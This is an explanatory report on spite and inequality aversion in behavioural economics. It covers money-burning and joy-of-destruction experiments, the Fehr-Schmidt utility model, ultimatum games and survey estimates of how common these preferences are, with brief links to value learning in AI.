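# Spite and inequality aversion in attitudes to AI futures

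## What spite and inequality aversion are, and how they differ

Spite and inequality aversion are social preferences, the economist's term for preferences about what other people get as well as what one gets oneself. A spiteful person wants someone else to be worse off for its own sake, regardless of who is ahead. An inequality-averse person dislikes unequal outcomes enough to give something up to avoid them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which strangers divide, give away or destroy small sums of real money. Fehr and Charness (2023) review three decades of this work in *Social Preferences* and conclude that a large majority of people have some social preference and only a minority are purely self-interested.

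Spite and inequality aversion may both affect how people judge a future with advanced AI. An all-or-nothing position is the view that advanced AI should either benefit everyone on acceptable terms or not exist. People may hold it because they dislike inequality, but also out of distrust, fear or a conviction about justice. Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want or value from their choices, words or judgements and acts on it. If some of those choices are spiteful, the system's designers have to decide how it should treat them.

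### Six motives for one act

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 491 people in Britain 40 pence each, which they could keep or partly spend on destroying a stranger's bonus. The stranger had earned the £1.00 bonus by counting small pictures in a grid, in some cases with an AI model's help. Each penny spent removed five pence of the bonus, so 20 pence removed all of it, and nobody gained any money from this. Economists call this kind of task money burning.

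At least six motives could lead someone to pay in a situation like this one. Envy is pain at having less than another person, and reducing what the other person has can ease it. Spite is the wish for another person to lose, for its own sake, whether or not they have more. Retribution is the wish to see someone harmed because one believes they did wrong. Desert is the idea that people should get what their effort or conduct has earned, and someone who holds it may destroy a bonus that looks like a windfall. Fear of being attacked leads people to strike first; *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* defines such preemptive behaviour as a costly action that harms another person to remove a potential threat. Strategic sabotage is destruction meant to protect or advance one's own interests, without wanting the harm for its own sake, as when a contestant damages a rival's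 entry.

Spite and inequality aversion lead to different choices in some circumstances. The table shows whether a person moved by only one of these motives would pay to destroy someone else's money.

| Motive | Target is richer | Target is poorer | Target earned the gain | Act is secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | Yes | No | Yes, if the target is still ahead | Yes |
| Spite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and more readily, since nobody can retaliate |
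| Retribution | Only for a wrong | Only for a wrong | No, if the target earned it honestly | Yes, unless the target is meant to know |
| Desert | Only if the gain is undeserved | Only if the gain is undeserved | No | Yes |
| Fear of being attacked first | Only if the target can strike | Only if the target can strike | Makes no difference | Yes, if it disarms the target |
| Strategic sabotage | Only if it pays | Only if it pays | Makes no difference | Yes, unless the aim is to deter |

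People mix these motives, and a single choice seldom isolates one. The bonus experiment does exclude fear, because the stranger had no way to attack, and strategic sabotage, because burning earned the participant nothing. Envy, spite, retribution and desert remain possible motives for paying.

Public restraint is poor evidence that someone has no spite, because fear of reprisal can hide a wish to destroy. In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2008), the economists Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh let pairs of players destroy each other's money. When random losses could hide who was responsible, players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions. When everyone could see who had done it, destruction was rare and victims retaliated immediately.

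Separating fear from spite requires a different experiment. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes a preemptive strike game in which two players each start with, say, 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds to decide whether to press a button. If neither presses, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, costs the other player 1,000 yen and disables the other's button. A player might press out of fear of being attacked, or out of spite, since the attacker finishes 900 yen ahead. Experimenters can remove the fear by giving only one player a working button. In one study in *War or Peace?*, Americans imagined playing a one-sided game like this against a Chinese or a Japanese player. They rated their likelihood of attacking at about 2 on a scale with a neutral point of 4, which suggests that first strikes in the ordinary game are mostly defensive. However, their answers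 were hypothetical, and few people like to describe themselves as spiteful.

Envy and retribution are harder to distinguish, because someone cheated by a partner usually loses money and ends up with less than the partner at the same time, as the review *Punishment* points out. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, separated the two with a game in which theft always cost the victim the same amount but only sometimes left the victim poorer than the thief. Victims punished only when they ended up poorer. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, came to the opposite conclusion from an online game in which participants responded mainly to having a loss inflicted on them and did not reliably punish inequality that had arisen without one. The findings conflict less than the titles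 do, because every victim in the earlier game had suffered a loss. Both results fit a person who punishes when a wrong has also left them with less than the wrongdoer.

People disagree about what counts as earning, which complicates the column on earned gains. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which participants invested money at a randomly assigned rate of return, either four-fold or two-fold, and then divided the joint proceeds. Suppose two people invest 100 each and end up with 400 and 200. A libertarian, in the experimenters' terms, thinks each is entitled to what they produced. A liberal egalitarian counts only the investments, which were equal, and so wants 300 each. A strict egalitarian wants 300 each whatever anyone invested. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 18.4 percent of their participants were libertarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians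 and 43.5 percent strict egalitarians. So some observers would see the luckier investor's extra money as earned, but most would see it as a windfall. Fehr and Charness conclude that a person who refuses to share may care a great deal about fairness and think that sharing would be unfair, and the same point applies to burning.

Spite also differs from sadism, the wish for another to suffer. A spiteful person can be satisfied once the stranger is a pound poorer, even if the stranger never finds out, whereas a sadist wants the loss to hurt. Someone may be both, and want the loss because it will hurt. Choices about money rarely show which motive someone has. *Inferring Hidden Motives (2025)*, which presents a statistical model for inferring people's motives from their choices, treats a negative weight on another person's payoff as the signature of "spite or sadism" and does not distinguish between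 the two.

Other writers define spite differently. *Prejudice driven spite (2025)* defines it by behaviour, as harming others even at a loss to oneself. By that definition, every motive in the table produces spite whenever it leads someone to accept a loss in order to harm others. McCarthy-Jones (2021), in *Psychologist explains why spite could destroy liberal democracy*, distinguishes "counter-dominant" spite, which pulls down people who have risen above the rest, from "dominant" spite, which accepts a loss in order to keep an advantage. Counter-dominant spite is close to what the table lists as envy. Dominant spite is a liking for being ahead, which envy cannot explain.

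### The Fehr-Schmidt model

The standard model of inequality aversion dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the following utility function for a person who compares their payoff with one other person's:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the person's own payoff and y is the other person's. Each "max" term equals the gap between the payoffs when the gap runs in the stated direction and zero otherwise, so at most one term is nonzero. The parameter α (alpha) is the weight on disadvantageous inequality, or having less than the other person, which economic models call envy. β (beta) is the weight on advantageous inequality, or having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because a person with a β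 of 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink their own lead. They set no upper limit on α.

The formula predicts when envy will lead someone to pay to reduce another person's money. Suppose a person who is behind gives up one unit of money to destroy d units of the other's. They lose 1 directly, but the gap shrinks by d − 1, which is worth α(d − 1) to them. This is worthwhile if d is at least (1 + α)/α. In the bonus experiment, where giving up one unit destroyed five, anyone with an α above 0.25 should destroy the other's money.

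However, they should not burn all of the stranger's money. Suppose a participant with an α of 0.467, which is near the averages in published estimates, compares their own 40 pence with the stranger's 100. Their utility is 40 − 0.467 × 60, or about 12. Spending 15 pence brings both people down to 25 pence, which closes the gap and raises the participant's utility to 25. Spending a sixteenth penny would put the participant ahead without reducing their envy any further, so an inequality-averse person stops at 15.

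A spiteful person does not stop. Formally, spite is a negative weight on the other's payoff at every point, whereas an inequality-averse person gives the other's payoff a negative weight when behind and a positive one when ahead. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, show that spite in this sense is a special case of the same formula. Setting β equal to −α turns it into

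U = (1 + α)x − αy

whoever is ahead. With α again at 0.467, this participant also starts at a utility of about 12 and also reaches 25 after spending 15 pence. But spending the full 20 pence, which leaves 20 pence against nothing, raises utility to about 29. The final five pence are what distinguish the spiteful participant from the envious one, although a person who thought the whole bonus undeserved would spend them too.

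All this depends on what people compare. Both sides in the experiment also received fixed fees, and with those included, the participant had £2.65 and the stranger had £2.00. An inequality-averse person who looked at total pay would have burned nothing. Fehr and Schmidt concede that their theory does not settle which comparison people make, and that this is an empirical question.

Their published model also excludes spite by assumption, since it does not allow β to fall below zero. They made this assumption for convenience, writing that people who enjoy being ahead "clearly exist" but have virtually no effect on the equilibrium of the games the model was meant to explain. This is a reasonable basis for leaving spite out of a theory of markets and bargaining, but it also means that a good fit between the model and behaviour in those games provides little evidence about how many people are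 spiteful.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game did more than any other game to bring social preferences into economics. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they split the pot as proposed; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the pot and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Responders often refused the low offers. If responders had cared only about money, they would have accepted any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would have offered almost nothing.

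Inequality aversion explains the refusals. Let the pot be 1 and the offer s, with s less than a half. Accepting gives the responder s and leaves them behind by 1 − 2s, so their utility is s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing gives both players zero, and a utility of zero. The responder therefore rejects any offer below

α / (1 + 2α)

When α is 0.467, the threshold is 0.467/1.934, or about 24 percent of the pot. If the pot is £10, an offer of £2 leaves the responder £6 behind the proposer and yields a utility of 2 − 0.467 × 6, or about −0.8, so the responder gives up £2 to make the proposer lose £8. An offer of £3 yields about 1.1, so the responder accepts it. A higher α raises the threshold, to a third of the pot when α is 1 and four ninths when α is 4, but the threshold never reaches a half.

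A spiteful responder rejects exactly the same offers as an inequality-averse responder with the same α. Anyone offered less than half the pot is behind, and the two formulas are identical for a person who is behind. Rejections in the ultimatum game therefore cannot distinguish envy from spite.

A responder may reject an unequal offer out of dislike for the inequality itself or to punish the proposer for being greedy, and Fehr and Schmidt leave open which motive makes α positive. They cite an experiment by Blount that compared offers chosen by proposers with offers generated by a random device. Some responders refused unequal offers even from the device, when nobody was to blame. But the minimum they would accept was significantly higher when a person had made the offer, so blame contributes to rejections in addition to the dislike of being behind.

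Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe list spite, reciprocity, inequality aversion, fairness, anger and frustration among earlier researchers' explanations for rejections. They then ask whether moral concern could be responsible instead. They model it as universalisation, in which a moral person gives some weight, κ (kappa), to what they would earn if everyone acted as they do. Moral concern alone never leads anyone with a κ below 1 to refuse money, because if everybody refused low offers, more money would be lost for no gain. In their model, a responder rejects positive offers if and only if α is above zero.

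Morality still matters because it amplifies the effect of α. The more weight a responder puts on the universal case, the less the money offered counts against their dislike of being behind. If money has constant value, their formula gives a threshold of α/(1 − κ + 2α) for a responder who would offer at least that much as proposer. A κ of 0.25, the average in the sample they analysed, raises the threshold in the earlier example from 24 percent to about 28 percent.

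The paper uses "spite" for α, which this report calls envy, so in this report's terms it concludes that envy drives rejections. That conclusion depends on the paper's utility function, which leaves out reciprocity. A responder who rejects an offer in order to punish greed would therefore appear to have a positive α. The result shows only that one popular form of moral reasoning cannot produce rejections without some aversion to being behind.

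Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated α and β from the choices of 96 participants, mostly students, in an earlier experiment at Tilburg University. They used the estimates to predict behaviour in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where one person divides the money and the other has no say. They predict that two groups would reject low offers. One, 29 percent of the sample, has an α of 0.13 and a β of 0.22, and would give away nearly 40 percent of the money as dictators. The other, 38 percent, has an α of 0.28 and a β of −0.30, and would give nothing. The predicted rejection thresholds are far too low, about 3 percent of the pot on average against 33 percent in a comparable experiment, and the two economists treat the exercise as qualitative. By the definitions above, the generous rejecters are inequality averse and the others are spiteful, with nearly the same negative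 weight on the other player's money whether they are behind or ahead. The groups differ in how they behave when they have more than the other player, a position that a responder facing a low offer is never in.

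## Laboratory experiments in which people pay to destroy others' money

Unlike the ultimatum game, money-burning experiments can separate spite from envy, because participants can pay a price set by the experimenter to destroy the money of someone richer, poorer or equally well off. Economists have run dozens of these experiments since the late 1990s. Many participants burn others' money, and some burn a great deal. They mostly target richer participants, and some burn money only because someone has burned theirs or because they expect someone to.

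### Burning in groups of four

For *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald brought 116 people, mostly students, to Warwick University in July 1998 and seated them in groups of four behind screens. Each session began with ten rounds of betting. In each round, players received 100 "doblons", an experimental currency worth 0.6 pence each, and could bet any part of them. They had a one-in-three chance of keeping their stake and winning twice its value; otherwise they lost it. The odds were fair, so betting spread earnings out without raising them on average.

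Zizzo and Oswald then widened the gaps in money between players. Two players in each group received 130 doblons a round instead of 100, plus a gift of 500 before the final stage. The extra money came to 800 doblons, worth £4.80. These players were chosen because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone in the group knew this. By the final stage the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

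Each player now saw everyone's total and decided once, anonymously, how much of each person's money to "eliminate". Eliminating one doblon cost the player 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 doblons, depending on the session. Nobody could keep what they eliminated. The separate £3 fee for taking part could not be eliminated.

Among these players, 62.5 percent burned money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings to burning. The decision whether to burn showed no relation to the price, although Zizzo and Oswald had expected the highest price to stop burning. The average amount burned fell from 940 doblons at the three lower prices to 525 at the highest, but players at that price still spent an average of 14.6 percent of their own earnings on burning.

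Most burners were what Zizzo and Oswald call rank egalitarian. They burned at least as much of the richest other player's money as of the second richest's, and at least as much of the second richest's as of the poorest's. About 81 percent of the poorer players and 71 percent of the richer ones followed this pattern. The correlation between a victim's rank and the amount burned was 0.58, compared with 0.16 in simulations of random burning, where some correlation appears because the rich have more to lose.

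The favoured and unfavoured players chose different targets. Unfavoured players burned roughly one more doblon for each extra doblon that someone had received as a gift, and they burned betting winnings much less heavily. Favoured players burned winnings about twice as heavily as gifts. About 15 percent of the favoured burners took as much or more from the unfavoured players as from the other favoured one, which no unfavoured burner did. Zizzo and Oswald attribute the unfavoured players' choices to a belief that the gifts were undeserved, and the favoured players' choices to retaliation in advance. One favoured player explained burning others' money by saying afterwards, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players". The evidence for the first explanation is indirect, because the players with gifts were nearly always the richest as well, and only a regression separates the effect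 of gifts from the effect of wealth.

Confusion explains little of the burning. Of the 106 players whose questionnaire answers showed they understood the task, 62 percent burned others' money. In about half of the sessions, the experimenters told players aloud that they could not gain by eliminating other people's money. Among players who understood the task, 58 percent burned money in the sessions with this reminder, compared with 67 percent in the other sessions, but there was more destruction overall with the reminder.

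### What inequality aversion predicts

Under Fehr and Schmidt's two-person formula, burning is worthwhile for someone who is behind if each unit they pay destroys more than 1 + 1/α units, or about 3.1 when α is 0.467. At the four prices used at Warwick, each unit paid destroyed 50, 20, 10 or 4 units, so a person with this α who was behind should have burned at every price, which fits the flat response to price.

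However, the Warwick players were in groups of four, and for groups larger than two, Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps over all the other players. When the poorest of four players pays to burn another player's money, the gap to that player shrinks, but the gaps to the other two grow by the amount paid. The threshold for the poorest player is therefore three times as high as in a two-player game, 3(1 + 1/α), or about 9.4 when α is 0.467. The table shows how strong envy must be to justify burning at each price.

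| Price of destroying one unit | Units destroyed per unit paid | Lowest α that justifies burning, two players | Lowest α, poorest of four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.00 |

A person with an α of 3 would turn down £4 out of £10 in the ultimatum game, which few people do. The group version of the model therefore predicts that most burners will stop burning as the price rises from 0.1 to 0.25. At Warwick, players burned less money at the highest price, but about as many of them burned some as at lower prices. This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because with 116 players spread over four prices, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the number of burners.

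Other results are harder to reconcile with the formula. Players' own wealth had no bearing on how much they burned. If they were moved only by envy, they would burn only the money of people richer than themselves, so the richest player in each group would burn nothing and the poor would burn the most. The formula also counts only how much money people have, so it cannot explain why unfavoured players treated gifts and winnings differently. Nor can it explain why some favoured players burned the money of people who were already poorer than they were.

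Rank egalitarianism is a smaller problem. In a 2000 draft of the paper, Zizzo and Oswald thank Fehr for pointing out that the linear version of the model "will not do". In that version every pound of a gap hurts equally, so a person who wants to burn £2 has no reason to burn the richest player's money rather than the second richest's. They would have a reason if large gaps hurt disproportionately. But even the linear model predicts the observed ranking for anyone who burns all the richer players down to their own level.

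### Burning in anticipation, and the option to steal

All four players at Warwick decided at the same time, so nobody could protect their money by burning first. But players who expected to lose money might still have wanted to hurt the people responsible, or to avoid ending up behind them. Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, tested whether such expectations explained the burning, using 72 players at Oxford. Everyone chose how much to burn, and the computer then carried out only one randomly selected player's choice. That player could not lose anything to the others, so had nothing to retaliate against.

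Even then, 47.9 percent of the players chose to burn money, and they chose to destroy an average of £6.59 each. The share is lower than at Warwick, but the mix of prices and the instructions also differed, and Zizzo found no significant difference between the two experiments. Expected retaliation may account for some of the burning at Warwick, but nearly half of the Oxford players were willing to pay to burn when they had no retaliation to expect. Favoured players were about as likely to burn as the others (47 percent against 49 percent), which again does not fit envy. Some players may still have burned the money of people they believed would have burned theirs, given the chance.

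In a third experiment, Zizzo let 127 players move money between people as well as destroy it. Each paid a flat fee of 10 percent of their own earnings and could then do as much of either as they liked. In about half the sessions, players could also take other people's money for themselves.

The flat fee makes this a good test of spite, because once a player had paid it, any further burning was free. A spiteful player would have wiped out everyone else's earnings, whereas an envious player would have stopped once nobody was ahead of them. Of 32 players who took some action in the sessions without theft, only two burned everything the others had. Players with a milder spite might have held back out of conscience, so two is the minimum number of spiteful players.

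The players who could steal also held back, leaving on average between £5.12 and £12.53 per person untaken, depending on the condition. About a third of them both stole and burned. This is odd for a selfish or spiteful person, since stealing a pound costs the victim as much as burning it and makes the thief a pound richer. Zizzo infers that some players were aiming for a particular distribution of money.

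In the sessions without theft, players could have reduced inequality by moving money from the rich to the poor, at no extra cost. But they destroyed 20.2 percent of people's earnings and redistributed 6.2 percent. They mostly chose levelling down, which makes outcomes more equal by lowering the better off without raising anyone. Players mainly concerned for the poorest would have redistributed the money. Envy could explain why they destroyed it, because money given to a third player might put that player ahead of them too.

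This experiment also varied how deserved the advantage was. In half of the sessions, the extra money went as a prize to the two players who had earned the most from betting, instead of to the first two in alphabetical order. Players burned, moved and stole less in total when the advantage was a prize. In the published account, *Inequality and Procedural Fairness in a Money-Burning and Stealing Experiment*, Zizzo (2004) concludes that perceptions of fairness depended on more than relative payoffs and differed between favoured players and the rest.

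### Destruction when nobody starts ahead

Joy-of-destruction games remove inequality as a motive by starting both players with the same amount of money, at least on average. An inequality-averse player then has no reason to destroy the other player's money unless they expect the other player to destroy theirs, but a spiteful player will pay to destroy the other's money if the price is low enough.

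In *The pleasure of being nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh also tried to avoid a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants. People whose only task is to decide whether to destroy money may conclude that they are expected to destroy it. The 40 students in this experiment, at Tilburg University, therefore spent most of their time rating magazine advertisements for pay. After each round of ratings, they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. They did so in 8.5 percent of decisions when the partner could see it, and in almost 40 percent when random losses could hide it.

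Envy does not explain the difference. Players who had received few advertisements to rate could expect to be poorer than their partner, but they destroyed no more than other players. When players could hide what they did, their losses in the previous round also had little effect on their choices. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that people take pleasure in being nasty, but they concede that players may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same.

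Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, reduced the game to one round and charged players for destroying the other player's money. In one version, chance might destroy that money anyway. Significantly more players paid in this version, although someone who cared only about the other player's loss should have been less willing to, since the money might disappear for free. The share who paid rose from 10 percent to 25 percent, according to Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*. This suggests that people dislike being responsible for harm, and that they do more of it when the harm might have happened by chance. Deciding as a group may have a similar effect, since Bauer and colleagues, in *Nastiness in Groups*, found that it makes people more willing to pay to harm others.

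Staněk and colleagues set out to measure how many burners are only responding to the other player. They gave 300 Czech and Slovak students three decisions:

- In the standard game, both players had 60 crowns, about €2.30, and could destroy 30 of the other's for free.
- In a conditional version, students stated whether they would burn if their partner had burned in the standard game, and whether they would if the partner had not.
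- In a one-sided version, students had 30 crowns and could burn half of the 60 crowns belonging to someone who had no decision to make.

A spiteful student always burns the other person's money, meaning they pay to destroy it. An inequality-averse student burns the money of the richer, passive person, and also burns a partner's money if the partner burns theirs. A reciprocal student also burns the money of a partner who burns theirs, but leaves the passive person's money alone.

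By this test, 1.7 percent of the students were spiteful, 6 percent were inequality averse and 45 percent were reciprocal, while 45.3 percent never burned any money. Only 26 students burned money in the standard game, of whom five were spiteful and 15 were reciprocal. Hiding the act made no significant difference, although the sample was large enough to give a 93 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as Abbink and Herrmann's.

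These results weaken the case for a widespread joy of destruction, but they are also hard to reconcile with inequality aversion. Since burning was free, even the slightest envy should have led a student with 30 crowns to cut a passive person's 60 down to 30. Fewer than one in ten did so, whereas most people at Warwick had paid to burn others' money.

Staněk and colleagues had the students take part in a different experiment first, to make demand effects less likely. Some of the burning in earlier studies may therefore have come from people who felt that the task called for it. But the Czech experiment also had much smaller gaps between people and no gifts to resent, so it cannot show how much of the burning came from them.

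The 45 percent figure counts people who said they would burn their partner's money if their partner burned theirs. Most of them did not burn any in the standard game, where they had to guess what their partner would do, so the figure measures a readiness to retaliate more than a habit of burning.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Some people pay to harm others who have benefited them. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common project that pays everyone equally, so those who contribute least end up richest. Members can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. They mostly punish people who contribute little, but some also punish those who contribute a lot, which economists call antisocial punishment.

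Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran this game in 16 cities around the world. In some cities participants punished high contributors as heavily as low ones, while in others they punished almost only low contributors. Antisocial punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

Inequality aversion cannot explain why a low contributor would punish a high contributor, because the high contributor is the poorer of the two. Spite could explain it, but so could revenge, since low contributors have often just been punished and may guess who punished them. The differences between cities also make it hard to generalize from the rate in any one laboratory to people in general.

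### Earned and unearned gaps

If people burn others' windfalls because they think them undeserved, they should burn less when the richer person has worked for the money. *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) compared the two cases by pairing 184 people with someone richer. Only the poorer person could decide whether to burn the other's money, which rules out retaliation. In one condition a computer assigned the money at random, and in the other the amount depended on how many times a person clicked a mouse in a minute.

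Of the people who faced a random gap, 32 percent burned money, compared with 39 percent of those who faced a gap based on clicking. The difference is not statistically significant. But people who burned money bought much more destruction when the gap depended on clicking, an average of 6.4 units against 3.3 in the random condition. The maximum was ten units, which was enough to make the two people equal. Celse suggests that people feel more envy when they have worked hard and still end up with less.

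This contradicts Zizzo's finding that prizes provoked less aggression than arbitrary gifts. The design may help explain the conflict. In both conditions, every person with a decision to make was the poorer one in the pair, who could receive only €4 or €16, while the richer one could receive €8, €20 or €32. Clicking affected the size of the gap but never reversed it. Players who noticed this may have felt cheated and may not have regarded the other person's money as earned.

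Celse's experiment is also a cleaner test of the two-person model than the Warwick experiment, because the players really were in pairs. Each euro paid destroyed between €2 and €29, depending on the pair. Under the model, a person with an α of 0.467 should have burned nothing in the pair with €16 and €20, where each euro destroyed only €2. In the other four pairs, where each euro destroyed at least €5, the same person should have kept burning until the two players had equal amounts. About two-thirds of people burned nothing, and those who burned stopped well short of equality on average. Differences in α can explain why only some people burned, but not why they stopped partway, because in the linear model, if the first unit is worth burning, so is every further unit until the two people are equal.

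### What the experiments show together

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) combined 95 experimental studies published or circulated since 2000 in their review *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*. Of these, 51, with about 16,800 participants, used money-burning or joy-of-destruction games. Participants destroyed money in 23 percent of decisions in the money-burning games, where players usually start with unequal amounts, and in 34 percent in the joy-of-destruction games, where they start with equal amounts.

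The two groups of studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that equality makes people more destructive. But after adjusting for other features of the experiments, Karakostas and colleagues still found no clear sign that people who are behind through bad luck destroy more. They suggest that people who are behind may expect richer players not to destroy their money, and may hold back in return. The studies may also be too different from one another to reveal an effect of inequality. Fairness of procedure had a more consistent effect. When everyone had received equal money or equal pay for effort, participants chose to destroy others' money about 9 percentage points less often.

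Within the two kinds of burning game, people destroyed less often when they had to pay for it, contrary to what the Warwick results suggested. Having to pay made no clear difference to the average share of money destroyed. The studies set prices in too many different ways for Karakostas and colleagues to compare anything beyond free and costly destruction. They found no reliable effect of letting victims see who was responsible, so the large effect of hiding responsibility at Tilburg may not be typical.

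In their review, Karakostas and colleagues also consider whether people burn money because the experiment gives them nothing else to do. They accept that this may raise the rate of burning in the simplest designs, but point to an experiment by Sadrieh and Schröder that tried to control for it and still found destruction. A wish to do something also cannot explain why people burn more under some conditions than others, or why they single out the rich. The differences between conditions are therefore a more reliable guide to people's motives than the average rate of burning.

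Selective publication does not seem to have inflated the reported rates of destruction, since published studies reported less destruction than unpublished ones. Participants in field and online experiments destroyed more than those in laboratories, so the behaviour is not limited to students in laboratories.

Small stakes are a more serious limitation. At the lowest Warwick price, a player could destroy £1 of someone's money for 2 pence, and people willing to pay 2 pence to destroy someone's money may never be willing to pay £200. Zizzo and Oswald note that people still refuse unfair ultimatum offers when the pot is larger, but they call this evidence only suggestive and leave the question to further experiments. Celse's experiment used larger sums than most, and a person with €16 had to give up €4 to bring the richer player down to their own level.

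## How common these preferences are in the population

Rates of money burning are a poor guide to how common envy and spite are in the wider population, because they vary greatly with the design of the experiment and often come from students. Better evidence comes from estimates of α and β across many experiments, tests on broad samples, and surveys about taxes and inequality. Most people in these samples care about what others get, and in several countries the largest group dislikes inequality. Few people are consistently spiteful, and many who dislike inequality accept it when they think the richer person earned the money.

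### The average strength of inequality aversion

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The mean α, the weight on having less than the other person, was 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The mean β, the weight on having more, was 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396. An earlier version, from July 2022, reported means of 0.426 and 0.290. The analysis does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and RePEc's page on Salvatore Nunnari lists it as a working paper.

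At these averages, someone with less money than another person would pay up to 32 cents to destroy a dollar of the other's money, and someone with more would pay up to 49 cents to give the other a dollar. The first figure is α/(1 + α), the limit in Nunnari and Pozzi's model. They report 87 cents, which is α/(1 − α) and does not follow from the model.

The ranges describe uncertainty about the means, and the individual estimates vary far more. The median α was only 0.12. In 57 of 145 cases α was zero or negative, meaning the participants did not, on average, mind being behind. A negative β means that people like being ahead, and 20 of the 144 estimates of β were negative, 12 of them significantly so.

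Most of these numbers are averages across a group of participants, which can hide opposite preferences. In one set of estimates from an experiment by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 12 percent of participants were quite envious, with an α of about 0.44, while the rest had values slightly below zero. The average was −0.04.

Estimates also depend on the task. The mean α was about 0.83 in strategic games, where each player's earnings depend on what the others do, and about 0.24 when one person chose between ways of dividing money. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α reflects reciprocity as well as inequality aversion in strategic games. An ultimatum experiment that Fehr and Charness describe supports this. Responders refused an offer of two units out of ten 44 percent of the time when the proposer could have offered five, but only 18 percent of the time when the proposer had no alternative.

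The lower figure for α is therefore the better guide to how people react to a gap that nobody is to blame for. A person with an α of 0.24 burns money only if each unit they spend destroys at least 5.2 units. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment with users of AI models, each penny spent destroyed five pence, so a participant with this α would narrowly decline to burn.

Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that researchers had held back unwelcome results. Correcting for this possibility would lower the mean α to 0.34 and raise the mean β to 0.40. On average, people would then mind being behind no more than being ahead, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. Even without the correction, the difference between the two means is not statistically significant.

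### Types of people

The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer designed the Equality Equivalence Test, which classifies each person separately. Participants choose repeatedly between an equal split of money and an unequal one. The unequal split sometimes leaves them with less than the other person and sometimes with more, and the amount they gain or lose by choosing it varies. Their choices reveal whether they put a positive or a negative weight on the other person's money when they are behind and when they are ahead. Altruists put a positive weight on it in at least one of these cases and a negative weight in neither.

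Fehr and Charness collected results from this test in their 2025 review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. The rows below do not add up to 100 percent because some people fit none of the types.

| Sample | Participants | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (five samples in Austria, Germany and Poland) | 92 to 280 each | 28–50% | 7–12% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
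| Denmark, broad sample | 885 | 47% | 23% | 9% | 20% |
| United States, broad sample | 1,000 | 28% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| Germany, broad sample, 2016 | 2,794 | 13% | 65% | 14% | 5% |
| Germany, broad sample, 2018 | 2,583 | 12% | 68% | 11% | 8% |

Students are much more selfish and much less inequality averse than the general population, so experiments with students probably understate how many people dislike inequality. Nunnari and Pozzi found no clear difference between students and others, but only four of the 42 experiments they analysed used representative samples.

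In the broad samples, 8 to 14 percent of people are classified as envious or spiteful, but fewer must be consistently spiteful. The category includes people who put a negative weight on the other person's money in one position and no weight on it in the other. For example, it includes someone who would pay to bring down a richer person but is indifferent to a poorer one, which is envy and not spite. A lower rate of consistent spite fits the burning experiment by Staněk and colleagues, who classified 1.7 percent of students as spiteful.

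Kerschbamer's test defines its types in advance. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, instead used a statistical algorithm to determine the number of types. In each of four data sets, they found three types: inequality averse, altruistic and predominantly selfish. The types were stable over time and predicted people's new choices as accurately as a model that treated every person as different.

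Fehr and Charness report the shares from this kind of analysis for three broad samples. In Switzerland, 51 percent of people were inequality averse in 2017 and 46 percent in a separate sample in 2020. In Denmark the share was 37 percent, well above the 23 percent in the table, so the estimate depends considerably on the method. Altruists made up 30 to 34 percent of each sample and selfish people 15 to 33 percent. Spiteful people were few and differed a good deal from one another, so the algorithm placed them among the selfish or the inequality averse instead of in a group of their own.

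More people reduce what others get when doing so costs them nothing. In Charness and Rabin's experiment with students, 31 percent chose 400 for each person over 400 for themselves and 750 for the other. But when the choice was between 400 each and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other, half of the students gave up the 25 so that the other person could have more.

### Compassion, envy and self-interest in support for redistribution

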